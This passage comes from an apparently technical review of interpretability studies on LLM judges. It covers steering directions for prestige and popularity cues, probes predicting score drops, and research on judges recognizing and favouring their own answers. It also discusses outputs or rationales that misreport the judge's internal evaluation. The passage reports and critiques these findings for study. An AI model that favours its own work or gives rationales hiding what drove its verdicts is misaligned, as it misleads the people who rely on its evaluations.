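The researchers estimated each direction only from pairs whose scores had changed by at least two points. In the last layers, this nearly guarantees that steering will work. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 6 without a label and a 4 with one. Just before the model writes the score, the two activations must differ in whatever way makes it write 4 instead of 6. A direction fitted to many such pairs will include that difference, and adding the direction to another answer's activation will tend to lower that answer's score too.

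If the scores had fallen because the answers contained real errors, a direction fitted to those pairs would also lower scores, but nobody would call it a bias direction. For all four cues in the table, the strongest edits were at layer 30 or 31 of a 32-layer model, where this problem is most serious. Random directions can't rule it out because, as the researchers note, a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one that sets the score. Directions from other types of bias are a better control, and they had a substantial effect.

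Steering at an earlier layer provides better evidence. For popularity, a boundary-based direction at layer 15 shifted scores by 1.74 points, close to the 1.66-point shift from the note itself. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that when judges scored a single answer, the score settled in roughly the last tenth of the network. The edit at layer 15 therefore probably changed information that later layers use to compute the score, not the score directly. However, the researchers built this direction from pairs they had selected for large score changes.

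Restricting the data in this way also hides how the label affects typical answers. Unfavorable prestige labels lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by only 0.38 points on average, so pairs with a two-point drop must be a minority, and the direction describes the cases in which the label mattered most. The researchers also tested subtracting the direction only on answers with large drops. They should apply the same subtraction to unlabeled answers, because if those scores rose just as much, the subtraction would be raising scores in general rather than correcting for the label.

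In other work, averaged directions had mixed success in reducing the influence of authority. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) built an authority direction from unlabeled answers to 100 questions, written in the style of an expert and of someone with low authority. Subtracting it made models defer less to expert endorsements. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models medical questions with a hint that attributed a wrong answer to people of varying expertise. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, the main judge in the seven-judge study. Hints from higher-status people had stronger effects, but steering with an averaged vector failed to undo them. As Kumar and Chopra describe the result, activation differences from individual questions reproduced many of the changed answers, while a direction averaged across questions had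 little effect. The way an authority label acts may therefore depend on the question, which an average can miss.

The edits in the seven-judge study also shifted scores 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as the written cues they were meant to imitate. The researchers had searched for the edit size that moved scores most while keeping at least 93% of outputs valid and preserving the ranking of answers at least as well as the written cue did. Edits that strong may take activations outside their ordinary range.

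The researchers claim only that moving activations along the direction is sufficient to change scores. They leave open whether a label also affects the score by other routes, and they name path patching as a way to investigate this. In the terms used earlier, the experiments show that the directions are causally influential and provide some inconclusive evidence that the judge causally uses them. That evidence comes mainly from the reverse steering on labeled answers and the edit at layer 15.

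### Detecting a cue and predicting its effect

The researchers separately tested whether a label could be detected in Llama-3.1-8B and whether its lowering of the score could be predicted. A predictor distinguished unlabeled answers from answers with unfavorable cues with an AUROC of 0.97. This is unsurprising because most of the cues were fixed phrases. For example, a text search for "previous reviewers" would find every popularity note.

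Predicting whether the score would fall by at least one point was harder. The researchers projected the activations at each layer onto two of the bias directions and trained a linear predictor on these projections, using six benchmarks. They tested it on new questions from those six and on SocialMaze, BBQ and GPQA, which were not used in training. They also trained an ensemble of decision trees that used additional features of the activations. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o-mini to read each answer and estimate whether a judge would mark it down.

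| Predictor | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, bias directions only | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Decision trees, more features | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the text | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The decision trees did best on familiar benchmarks, but their performance fell far more on new ones. Their extra features included general properties of the activations, which differ between a mathematics answer and an answer about social stereotypes. The trees could learn combinations of these features that predicted score drops on the six training benchmarks but not elsewhere. The linear predictor was less prone to this kind of overfitting. Its AUROC was also fairly stable, ranging from 0.80 to 0.83 when the researchers held out other sets of three benchmarks.

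Some of that success may come from detecting the cue. The researchers explain that the predictor has to recognize both that a cue is present and that it has moved the activations far enough to lower the score. This implies that the test set includes unlabeled answers, which by definition can't lose points because of a label. Suppose that half of the test answers are unlabeled, and that half of the labeled ones lose at least one point. Unlabeled answers then make up two thirds of the unaffected group. A predictor that knows only whether a label is present ranks every affected answer above these, and ties with the remaining third. Its AUROC is

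2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83

which is about what the linear predictor achieved. The study's actual proportions may be different, but the example shows why the AUROC among labeled answers alone would be more informative.

Even among labeled answers, recognizing the type of cue would help a predictor. Unfavorable popularity notes lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points on average, while exasperated wording lowered it by 0.07, so a predictor could do well by assigning a high risk to every answer with a popularity note. The strongest test would be to predict which answers will lose points when all of them carry the same note.

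The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is also uneven. GPT-4o-mini had no training examples and no information about how Llama-3.1-8B responds to each cue, whereas the activation-based predictors learned from thousands of scored answers. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples could learn which notes tend to lower scores, but the study lacks that baseline, as did Shaik and colleagues' test of their flip probe. The three unseen benchmarks contained the same types of notes in the same wording, so they test whether the predictor works on new questions, but not whether it would recognize a cue missing from its training data.

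Kumar and Chopra found that the authority direction in Gemma-4 tracked whether the prompt contained an endorsement but did not reliably control whether the model followed it. Adding the direction changed at most 10.6% of correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.7% when the same test was repeated. In the four other model families, the strongest edits changed 16 to 59%. As a control, they also added a factual note in the same format. It changed no more than 2.9% of answers, so in that setting an added sentence had little effect unless it endorsed an answer.

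The same label can have opposite effects on different documents within one judge. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four human-written documents for writing quality, changing only the author's name in the filename. Each judge scored every combination 152 times. Claude Sonnet gave a book excerpt 0.56 points less when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival model, but gave an economics exam answer 0.75 points more. Averaged over all four documents, its scores were only 0.10 points lower when the filename credited Claude. A probe that perfectly detected the name "Claude" would not show whether the name had raised or lowered a particular document's score.

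The main experiment had enough repetitions that its differences are unlikely to be random variation, but four documents are too few to show which properties of a text determine the effect. The effect also depended on how the judge received the label. Popov had to include the filename in the prompt text. In a small follow-up on the exam answer, Claude opened an uploaded file instead, and the advantage of the "Claude" label turned into a small penalty.

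In the seven-judge study, too, the effect of a cue depended on the content. The unfavorable popularity note lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA and by 1.03 on PubMedQA. The "known extremist" label lowered scores by 2.03 points on BBQ and by 0.55 on GSM8K.

### Judges that write no reasoning

The activation experiments used judges that gave a score immediately, without a rationale. The experiments can show that a label affects a score, but there is no written explanation to compare with the activations. Marioriyad and colleagues found that rationales rarely mention such labels, but they studied other judges and did not read activations.

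Writing a rationale before scoring did not protect GPT-4.1 from unfavorable cues. Under the strict prompt, these cues lowered its scores by an average of 0.35 points with a rationale and 0.36 without. Under the lenient prompt, they lowered scores by 0.86 with a rationale and 0.75 without. GPT-4.1's weights are not public, so the researchers could not check whether the label acted through the same kind of direction in both cases.

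When a judge reasons before scoring, a label can affect the score both directly and through the written reasoning. A note that 19% of reviewers liked an answer could lead the judge to write that the answer is unclear, which could then lower the score. The activation just before the score would reflect both the note and the criticism. To separate them, a researcher could remove the note from the prompt, keep the criticism, and have the judge produce only the score. If the score stayed low, the criticism would be enough to explain it, although the note might have caused the criticism. If the score rose, the note would also have acted directly, and a rationale that cited only the lack of clarity would be incomplete.

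## Self-recognition and self-preference in activations

A judge can favor its own answers even when the prompt does not say who wrote them. One possible explanation is that the judge's activations represent something like "I wrote this", and that this representation shifts the verdict toward the answer. This would require self-recognition, the ability to distinguish the model's own text from text by others. The preference could also arise without self-recognition if the judge's answers are better, if their wording is more familiar to it, or if it overlooks mistakes in them for the same reason it made them.

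Researchers have found activation directions that control whether a model labels a text as its own, and directions that change whether a judge picks its own answer. It is still unclear whether the two kinds of direction are related.

### How well a model recognizes its own text

Later work on both questions builds on *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024), which used four sets of roughly 1,000 texts each: highlights of news articles (CNN), one-sentence news summaries (XSUM), answers about Wikipedia passages (DOLLY) and continuations of documents such as Reddit posts (SAD). In a paired test, Llama was shown one of its own texts beside another author's and had to pick its own. It did better than chance on all four sets when the other author was human, and on every set except SAD when the other author was a language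 model.

Much of Llama's success at telling its own writing from that of other AI models came from length, because its texts were often longer. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, Llama mostly lost this ability, though it could still tell its own writing from human writing. This limits what self-recognition can explain about judges, because a judge usually compares two AI answers.

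Llama did less well when it saw one text at a time and had to say whether it had written that text. Ackerman and Panickssery counted how often Llama gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one, so guessing would score 50%. Llama scored 57.2% on CNN, 61.0% on XSUM, 52.3% on DOLLY and 65.8% on SAD, and the DOLLY figure is indistinguishable from guessing. The base model, which has the same architecture but no chat training, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Llama may therefore have learned during chat training what its own output looks like.

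### Building and cleaning the vector

To find a direction for authorship, Ackerman and Panickssery began with 734 pairs of Llama and human texts on which Llama had answered correctly and with high confidence. They asked Llama again whether it had written each text, this time as a choice between A and B, varying the wording of the options and which letter stood for Llama. They kept the 290 pairs on which Llama was right about both texts, then subtracted the mean activation for human texts from the mean for Llama's texts.

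This difference could include traces of the answer format, such as a tendency toward "Yes" or the word "I". To remove these traces, the researchers ran simple prompts that asked for "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and first-person or third-person words. They used the activation differences to compute a nuisance direction and projected it out of the vector.

At the last token before the answer, the tuned lens decoded the positive direction of the cleaned vector into words such as "my", "I" and "match", and the negative direction into "their", "different" and "other".

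Cleaning does not solve a problem with the selected pairs, which include only texts that Llama classified correctly. Llama's answer therefore always matches the true author in this data, so the vector could represent either who wrote the text or the answer Llama is about to give. Llama's errors would help separate these possibilities. If the activation on a human text that Llama wrongly classified as its own lay on the "self" side, the vector would be tracking Llama's answer rather than the text's author.

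### Steering and removal

Adding the vector in layers 14 to 16 of 32 made Llama answer that it had written practically every text, regardless of the actual author, and subtracting it made Llama answer that it had written practically none. On an unrelated question about a person's name, adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect, and subtracting a large multiple of it had a modest effect. The vector therefore does not simply make Llama more likely to agree.

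Removing the direction gives better evidence that Llama uses it when asked about authorship. Projecting it out at layer 16 reduced authorship claims from about 50% to under 30% and had no effect on unrelated tasks. But the claims fell whether or not Llama had written the text. The result shows that the direction contributes to saying "I wrote this", but is weaker evidence about whether it helps Llama tell its own texts from other people's.

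Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector to every token of the text under evaluation, but not to the last token before the answer, a procedure they call coloring. This could increase or decrease Llama's claims of authorship. In the paired test, coloring one of the two texts could change which one Llama identified as its own. The answer there was only "1" or "2", so an edit that merely favored the word "me" would not have had this effect.

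Removing the vector from the text tokens, however, had little effect. It lowered the probability of the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from an edit with no systematic effect. Llama evidently had other information about who wrote the text. The vector also seems to respond to a general style. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical. Most chat models write in a cheerful, conversational style, which fits Llama's trouble in telling its own writing from theirs.

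### Activations outside the judged text

A larger model recognizes its own writing much more reliably. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on 40 one-sentence summaries, 20 written by the model and 20 by people. The model correctly identified the source of about 90% of them. The average probability of the answer "Me" was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones.

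G. steered the model along a direction related to entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure what comes next. G. grouped activations by the entropy of an upcoming prediction, took the direction along which the group averages varied most, and added it in layers 0 to 28 of 80. The table gives the probability of "Me" after the strongest edits.

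| Tokens edited | Direction | Own summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| All | Lower entropy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All | Higher entropy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only those before the summary | Lower entropy | Little changed | 0.71 |
| Only the summary | Either | 0.06 | Low |

Editing the instructions before the summary was enough to make the model label most human-written summaries as its own. Editing the summary itself never had this effect. Edits to the summary in either direction made the model label its own summaries as written by others, perhaps because any large edit makes a text look unfamiliar. G. found that about 90% of the steering effect came from a part of the direction that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding text.

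These edits changed how readily the model claimed a text more than how well it recognized its own. The gap between its own and human summaries fell from 0.69 before steering to about 0.14 with the instructions edited. The experiment used only 40 summaries, and G. reports no comparison with random directions of equal size. No single probe direction had a correlation above about 0.58 with the answers, and G. concludes that several partly redundant signals contribute. G. reports spending considerable time on the self-recognition circuit without being able to identify it.

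These results differ from those of the coloring experiment, in which edits to the judged text worked. The two studies used models of different sizes, and Ackerman and Panickssery derived their direction from authorship answers, while G. derived one from uncertainty. Experiments on judges should edit the instructions and the answers separately, because an edit applied everywhere could change the verdict without changing how the judge represents either answer.

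### Justified and unjustified self-preference

To study preference, researchers need to know when a judge was wrong to choose its own answer. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each summarize 1,000 XSUM news articles in one sentence. Llama then judged the pairs. Three unrelated models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) served as "gold judges", and their majority vote decided which summary was better. The researchers dropped pairs on which order affected the verdict and sorted the others into groups:

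- Unjustified self-preference: Llama chose its own summary, and the gold judges preferred GPT-3.5's.
- Justified self-preference: Llama and the gold judges both preferred Llama's summary.
- Unbiased agreement: Llama and the gold judges both preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

One prompt hid the summaries' authors and asked for an answer of "1" or "2". Another labeled each summary with its author and told Llama to take its "own writing preferences" into account. When Llama chooses its own summary under the second prompt, it isn't clearly showing bias, because the instruction encourages that choice.

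They built steering vectors in two ways. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the mean activation over biased verdicts from the mean over unbiased ones. Optimization takes cases of unjustified self-preference and uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes Llama more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary and less likely to choose its own. For comparison, they also tried warning Llama about self-preference in the prompt and fine-tuning it with DPO on the gold labels. The table shows the reported share of verdicts that each method flipped.

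| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Justified self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| DPO fine-tuning | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Optimized vector, authors labeled | 23% | 83% | 78% |
| CAA vector, authors labeled | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| CAA vector, authors hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% |

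Three of the four vectors flipped 97% of the unjustified verdicts, but they also flipped between 47% and 93% of the justified ones. DPO corrected half as many errors but left about nine in ten correct verdicts unchanged.

### A push away from the judge's own answer

The CAA results are what one would expect from a vector that pushes the judge away from its own summary regardless of merit. Let the judge's margin for its own summary be q + s, where q reflects content and s is a bonus for its own work. Removing only the bonus leaves q. If Llama's view of the content roughly matches that of the gold judges, q is positive in the justified cases, so those verdicts should survive. A general push subtracts a constant c instead, leaving

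q + s − c

If c is large, this flips nearly every verdict for Llama's own summary, whether or not those verdicts were justified, and few verdicts for GPT-3.5's. Both CAA vectors produced this pattern. A constant push explains these two rows more simply than the suggestion by Barzdukas and colleagues that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation, though their suggestion may be true.

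The steering vector's effect may not concern authorship. In all three examples of steered verdicts that Barzdukas and colleagues print, Llama's summary comes first. If their tests used the same order, a vector that favored the answer "2" would also flip verdicts that favored Llama's summary and preserve those that favored GPT-3.5's. They name order bias as a major confounder for CAA. Reporting the flip rates separately for each order would show whether it explains the result.

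The optimized vectors are harder to explain as a push away from Llama's own work. When the authors were hidden, the vector flipped about half of the correct verdicts in both groups, so it often moved Llama toward its own summary. It seems to correct the cases it was optimized for and disrupt the rest.

The prompting row cannot be right as printed. It would mean that a warning about self-preference corrected no errors, yet overturned every justified verdict and 88% of the agreements. This is even less plausible because the warning told Llama to keep choosing its own summary when it was objectively better. Elsewhere, Barzdukas and colleagues define stability as the share of correct verdicts that an intervention preserves. If the last two numbers are shares preserved, the prompt had almost no effect. The result for the optimized vector with labeled authors would also make more sense, as a weak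 edit that corrected 23% of the errors and kept around 80% of the correct verdicts. The CAA rows do appear to be flip rates, because the text describes them that way.

The labels are least reliable in the unjustified group, where they matter most. People who checked 283 of the gold judges' decisions agreed with 84.7% of those in the justified group and 90.5% in the agreement group, but only 43.8% in the unjustified group. Given the overall agreement rate of 80.2%, between 31 and 62 of the checked decisions must have come from the unjustified group. In one printed example from this group, about an inquiry into Edinburgh's trams, Llama's summary names the first minister who announced the inquiry and says that costs had overrun, while GPT-3.5's omits the minister but mentions that the trams had begun running. Either choice seems defensible. Flipping 97% of the verdicts in this group therefore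 doesn't mean that 97% of errors were corrected.

### How much self-preference there is to explain

A judge may also pick its own worse answer because it cannot tell which answer is better. Five of the six researchers behind *Breaking the Mirror* examined this possibility in later work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference, and measured

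Δ = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the other model's worse answer)

When a judge guesses on hard questions, it gives its own answer a probability of about 50% even if that answer is worse, but its Δ is zero. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the preference that earlier methods counted as bias remained.

Llama-3.1-8B, the judge that Barzdukas and colleagues steered, chose its own worse answer with an average probability of 39.1% on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and its Δ was 6.8 points. On reading comprehension, the probability was 33.5% and Δ was −7.6 points, so Llama was more likely to choose another model's wrong answer than its own. Some judges, such as Qwen2.5-72B, kept a clear preference for their own answers. Qwen's Δ was about 20 points on both mathematics and general knowledge, though these estimates come from only 20 mathematics questions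 and 50 general knowledge questions.

If most unjustified verdicts are guesses, a steering vector built from them may mostly represent difficult pairs. Roytburg and colleagues warn that existing interventions risk targeting noise instead of self-preference. Applying the same replacement to the steering experiment would help test for this, because a vector that acts on self-preference should lower the judge's preference for its own answers much more than its preference for another model's equally weak ones.

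*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference using pairs of answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. They counted how often each model chose its own answer whichever answer came first. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had differences near zero.

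| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The baseline measures less than Yang and colleagues intend. By their definition, each pair of other models' answers enters twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge that consistently prefers either answer then scores one hit in two, and a judge that changes its verdict with the order scores none. The baseline is therefore half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts, whatever it likes about the answers. If C is that rate and the judge is equally consistent on pairs that include its own answer, the difference is

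C(o − ½)

where o is the share of consistent verdicts that its own answer wins. Llama-3.2-3B gave consistent verdicts on only about 1.4% of pairs, so its difference had to be near zero. DeepSeek-R1's difference looks moderate, but it implies that its own answers won only about 4% of its consistent verdicts.

By the same algebra, the subtraction cannot remove a preference for style. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and also writes them would get a positive score without recognizing its own answers. The study does show convincingly that self-preference is not universal, even among capable models. Yang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no access to activations. The judge picks the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer picked on most of these criteria wins. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models they applied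 it to.

Chae and colleagues had models pick sets of story elements rather than write stories, so writing style could not affect the judges' scores. When the sets were unlabeled, Kimi K2.6, one of the ten judges, scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than others' on a 7-point scale, but most other judges also rated its sets highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. A simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a set 50.7% of the time, so the sets still contained clues to which model had made them. The judges may have been unable to detect these clues, however, so the near-zero average does not show that they recognized their own work and judged it fairly.

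### Familiar text and shared mistakes

The main rival to self-recognition is that judges favor text they find easy to predict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this with perplexity. For an answer of N tokens y₁ to y_N to a prompt x, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

It is low when the model assigns each token a high probability, and a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model.

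Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. For six open models acting as judges, they grouped the answer pairs by difference in perplexity and compared each judge's choices with the human ones. Four of the judges favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At similar differences in perplexity, these four judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. The familiarity of low-perplexity text could therefore account for their self-preference without any recognition of authorship.

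The evidence is correlational, and easily predicted text may also be clearer or more conventional. Comparing the judges with people controls for these qualities only to the extent that people value them as much as the judges do. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where people preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other answer. Its perplexities were not available, so the perplexity explanation remains untested for GPT-4.

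Perplexity does not seem to drive a model's answers about authorship. In 99% of pairs on SAD, Llama's continuation had lower perplexity than the human one. Yet Ackerman and Panickssery found almost no correlation there between perplexity and Llama's answers, and the correlation was at most 0.16 in any comparison. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B had very little uncertainty on famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, but correctly answered that it had not written them. A judge could therefore prefer familiar text while basing its answers about authorship on something else.

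Familiarity also explains why judges often agree in their tastes. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 of these choices to estimate the models' extra preference for their own text, after accounting for the text's general appeal and each model's general liking for AI writing. This extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would very probably have detected an extra preference of 5 points, but could have missed one of 2 or 3. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

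These models do process their own writing differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers from all five and found that each had the lowest entropy while reading its own. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were in both this study and Żatuchin's data. A difference in familiarity measurable inside a model may therefore be too small to change many of its choices.

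Another explanation for self-preference is that a judge repeats the mistakes it made when writing the answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, which the researchers could check by running the code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say that it passed if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. If GPT-5 misunderstood the problem when writing the code, it could easily misunderstand it again when checking the code, without recognizing the code as its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) fits this account. It found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better, and that the harmful part persisted particularly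 on questions the judge had answered badly.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) altered the wording of answers to hide who had written them. This reduced harmful self-preference in DeepSeek-V3, but judges could still recognize their own answers when the two answers expressed different opinions. The reduction supports both the recognition and the familiarity explanations, because changing an answer's words removes clues to its author and also makes the answer less predictable for the judge.

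### From recognition to preference

The first evidence linking self-recognition to self-preference was a correlation. Arjun Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models favored their own news summaries more strongly when they were better at recognizing them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their replacement control. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own worse summaries a probability of 47% to 50%, but gave other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more, so these two judges no longer showed the preference that recognition was supposed to explain. Pombal and colleagues also report a relation between recognition and self-preference, but shared mistakes could contribute to both, since a judge may recognize an answer by the opinion it expresses.

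A blind judge may process its own text as familiar without forming the "I wrote this" representation that the authorship experiments found. When G. and Lindsey asked models whether someone else had written the beginning of their response, the models could often tell, but they used a separate mechanism that became active only just before they answered. The drop in entropy on their own text did not depend on this mechanism. Nobody asks a blind judge who wrote the answers, so the mechanism may not become active. A prompt that labels one answer as the judge's own is a different case, because Chae and colleagues found that such a label changes scores even when it is false.

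In Mukherjee and Sitaram's terms, the authorship vector is causally influential, and the drop after its removal is reasonable evidence that Llama uses it to answer questions about authorship. The self-preference vectors are also causally influential, but they overturn so many justified verdicts that it is doubtful they isolate a bias the judge relied on. The link between the two is untested. Neither Ackerman and Panickssery, who changed Llama's answers about authorship, nor Barzdukas and colleagues, who changed its preferences, measured the effect on the other behavior.

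Existing methods would be enough to test whether self-recognition drives self-preference. A researcher could take a judge that still prefers its own answers after the replacement control, hide which model wrote each answer, and equalize the answers' lengths. If recognition drives preference, adding the authorship vector to the activations on the other model's answer should make the judge favor that answer more. Removing the vector from the whole prompt should reduce the judge's preference for its own answers without changing its preferences between two other models' answers. Random vectors of equal size would serve as a control. The same design could test familiarity, since G. and Lindsey also found an internal representation of how surprising each incoming token is, and showed that editing it changes the model's uncertainty. If editing it also changed the winner, the judge would be favoring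 text for being predictable, though it could easily describe this as clarity in its rationale.

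## When the final output misreports the internal judgment

The experiments so far looked for factors that push a verdict in the wrong direction. A verdict can also go wrong at the last step, if the judge evaluates a text reasonably but its output misreports that evaluation. Work on answer formats suggests that this happens when the same model rates a text differently on a numerical scale than in a yes/no question. Researchers have also trained probes that agree with people far more often than the judges' own verdicts do, though it is less clear what those probes detect.

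### One pair of sentences, two answers

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake. The model answered 3 when the prompt asked for a similarity rating from 1 to 5, and "No" when it asked whether the sentences were similar.

These answers don't strictly contradict each other. A judge with a single internal similarity score of 3 would give both if it answered "Yes" only above 3.5. Its evaluation would stay the same, and only the conversion into an answer would differ. Feldhus and colleagues argue more generally that a judge computes one judgment and then passes it through separate components for each answer format.

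They tested the idea on Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B. The models judged how grammatical sentences were, whether one sentence was consistent with another, how similar two sentences were, how positive Yelp reviews were, and how helpful RewardBench responses were. Only the RewardBench task closely resembles the usual work of a language model judge.

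### Scoring the connections between components

The researchers built pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but opposite correct ratings, such as one with a grammatical sentence and one with an ungrammatical sentence. They called one prompt "clean" and the other "corrupted". They summarized the model's output as its expected rating,

EV = Σ r · P(r), for r from 1 to 5

The researchers then used a form of edge attribution patching to score the connections, or edges, between components. For an edge from a sender S to a receiver R at the same token, the score is

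m · (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

The gradient ∇R measures how sensitive the expected rating is to changes at the receiver. The factor m is +1 if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower. Each case covers half of the pairs, so without m, the scores of an edge that always carries the correct rating would cancel out. For edges between different tokens, the researchers multiply the change in the source token's value vector, which is the information that attention moves, by the attention weight.

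These scores are only linear estimates, so Feldhus and colleagues checked them with patching. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored the highest-scoring edges to their values from the clean run, and calculated

recovery = (EV_patched − EV_corrupted) / (EV_clean − EV_corrupted)

If two prompts have expected ratings of 4 and 2, and patching raises the lower one to 3.8, recovery is 0.9 because patching closed 1.8 points of the 2-point gap. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the gap on the median pair of prompts. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task. Restoring random edges recovered almost none of the gap.

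Two of the four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero. The other two were Llama-3.1-8B on sentence consistency, where recovery rose more slowly, and on Yelp, where it peaked at about 0.4 before falling.

In Gemma-3-27B, restoring five edges to their values from the clean run recovered the full gap on RewardBench. Feldhus and colleagues place these edges deep in the network, and the restored values already include the results of all earlier processing of the clean text. The edges can therefore carry a judgment that the rest of the network computed, even though they can't evaluate a response by themselves. The result shows where the judgment passes on its way to the output, which is useful for studying formats, but it is less informative about how the model forms the judgment.

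### Shared and format-specific components

For each task, the researchers traced a second circuit on the same texts, using a prompt that required a category such as "Yes" or "No". They call the components in both circuits the "Latent Evaluator" and those in only one circuit "Task Formatters". For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads were in both circuits, 9 were only in the rating circuit, and 5 were only in the category circuit.

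*How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (Liu, Mao and Wen, 2025), an earlier patching study, also described judging in stages. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether a document answered a query, and activations from a run with a relevant document were patched into a run with an irrelevant one. Patching the document's tokens had the most effect in early layers, the instruction's tokens in middle layers, and the last token from about layer 15 of 32 onward. A head in the last layer directly pushed the output toward "yes" or "no".

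Liu and colleagues found much the same pattern whether the prompt contained one document or two. But both prompts asked for "yes" or "no", so the main comparison did not vary the answer format. In pilot runs that asked for "document A" or "document B" instead, large differences appeared only at the last token in later layers. To check that the heads they had found mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 80 of them with average values. This reduced the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.91 to 0.47 on a test where random guessing scores 0.5. Doing the same to 80 random heads did not change the score.

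The order of the stages is less clear in the grammar circuits that Feldhus and colleagues describe. The three shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, at the end of Gemma-3-12B, while some of the format-specific heads are in layer 6. These heads therefore don't fit well with a shared evaluation followed by formatting. The MLPs fit better, since the shared ones are mainly in the middle layers.

The exact circuit also depends on the search method. A second gradient-based method found a circuit that shared about 42% of its edges with the first, far more than expected by chance. The circuit from a method that tests edges one at a time shared only 2 to 5% with either, although that comparison used just ten pairs of prompts.

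### Removing the shared components

If the shared components are specific to judging, removing them should damage judgments more than factual knowledge. Feldhus and colleagues set the components' outputs to zero and then tested the models' knowledge. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs in three trials. The table shows the percentage of clinical knowledge questions answered correctly.

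| Model | Unedited | Shared components removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |

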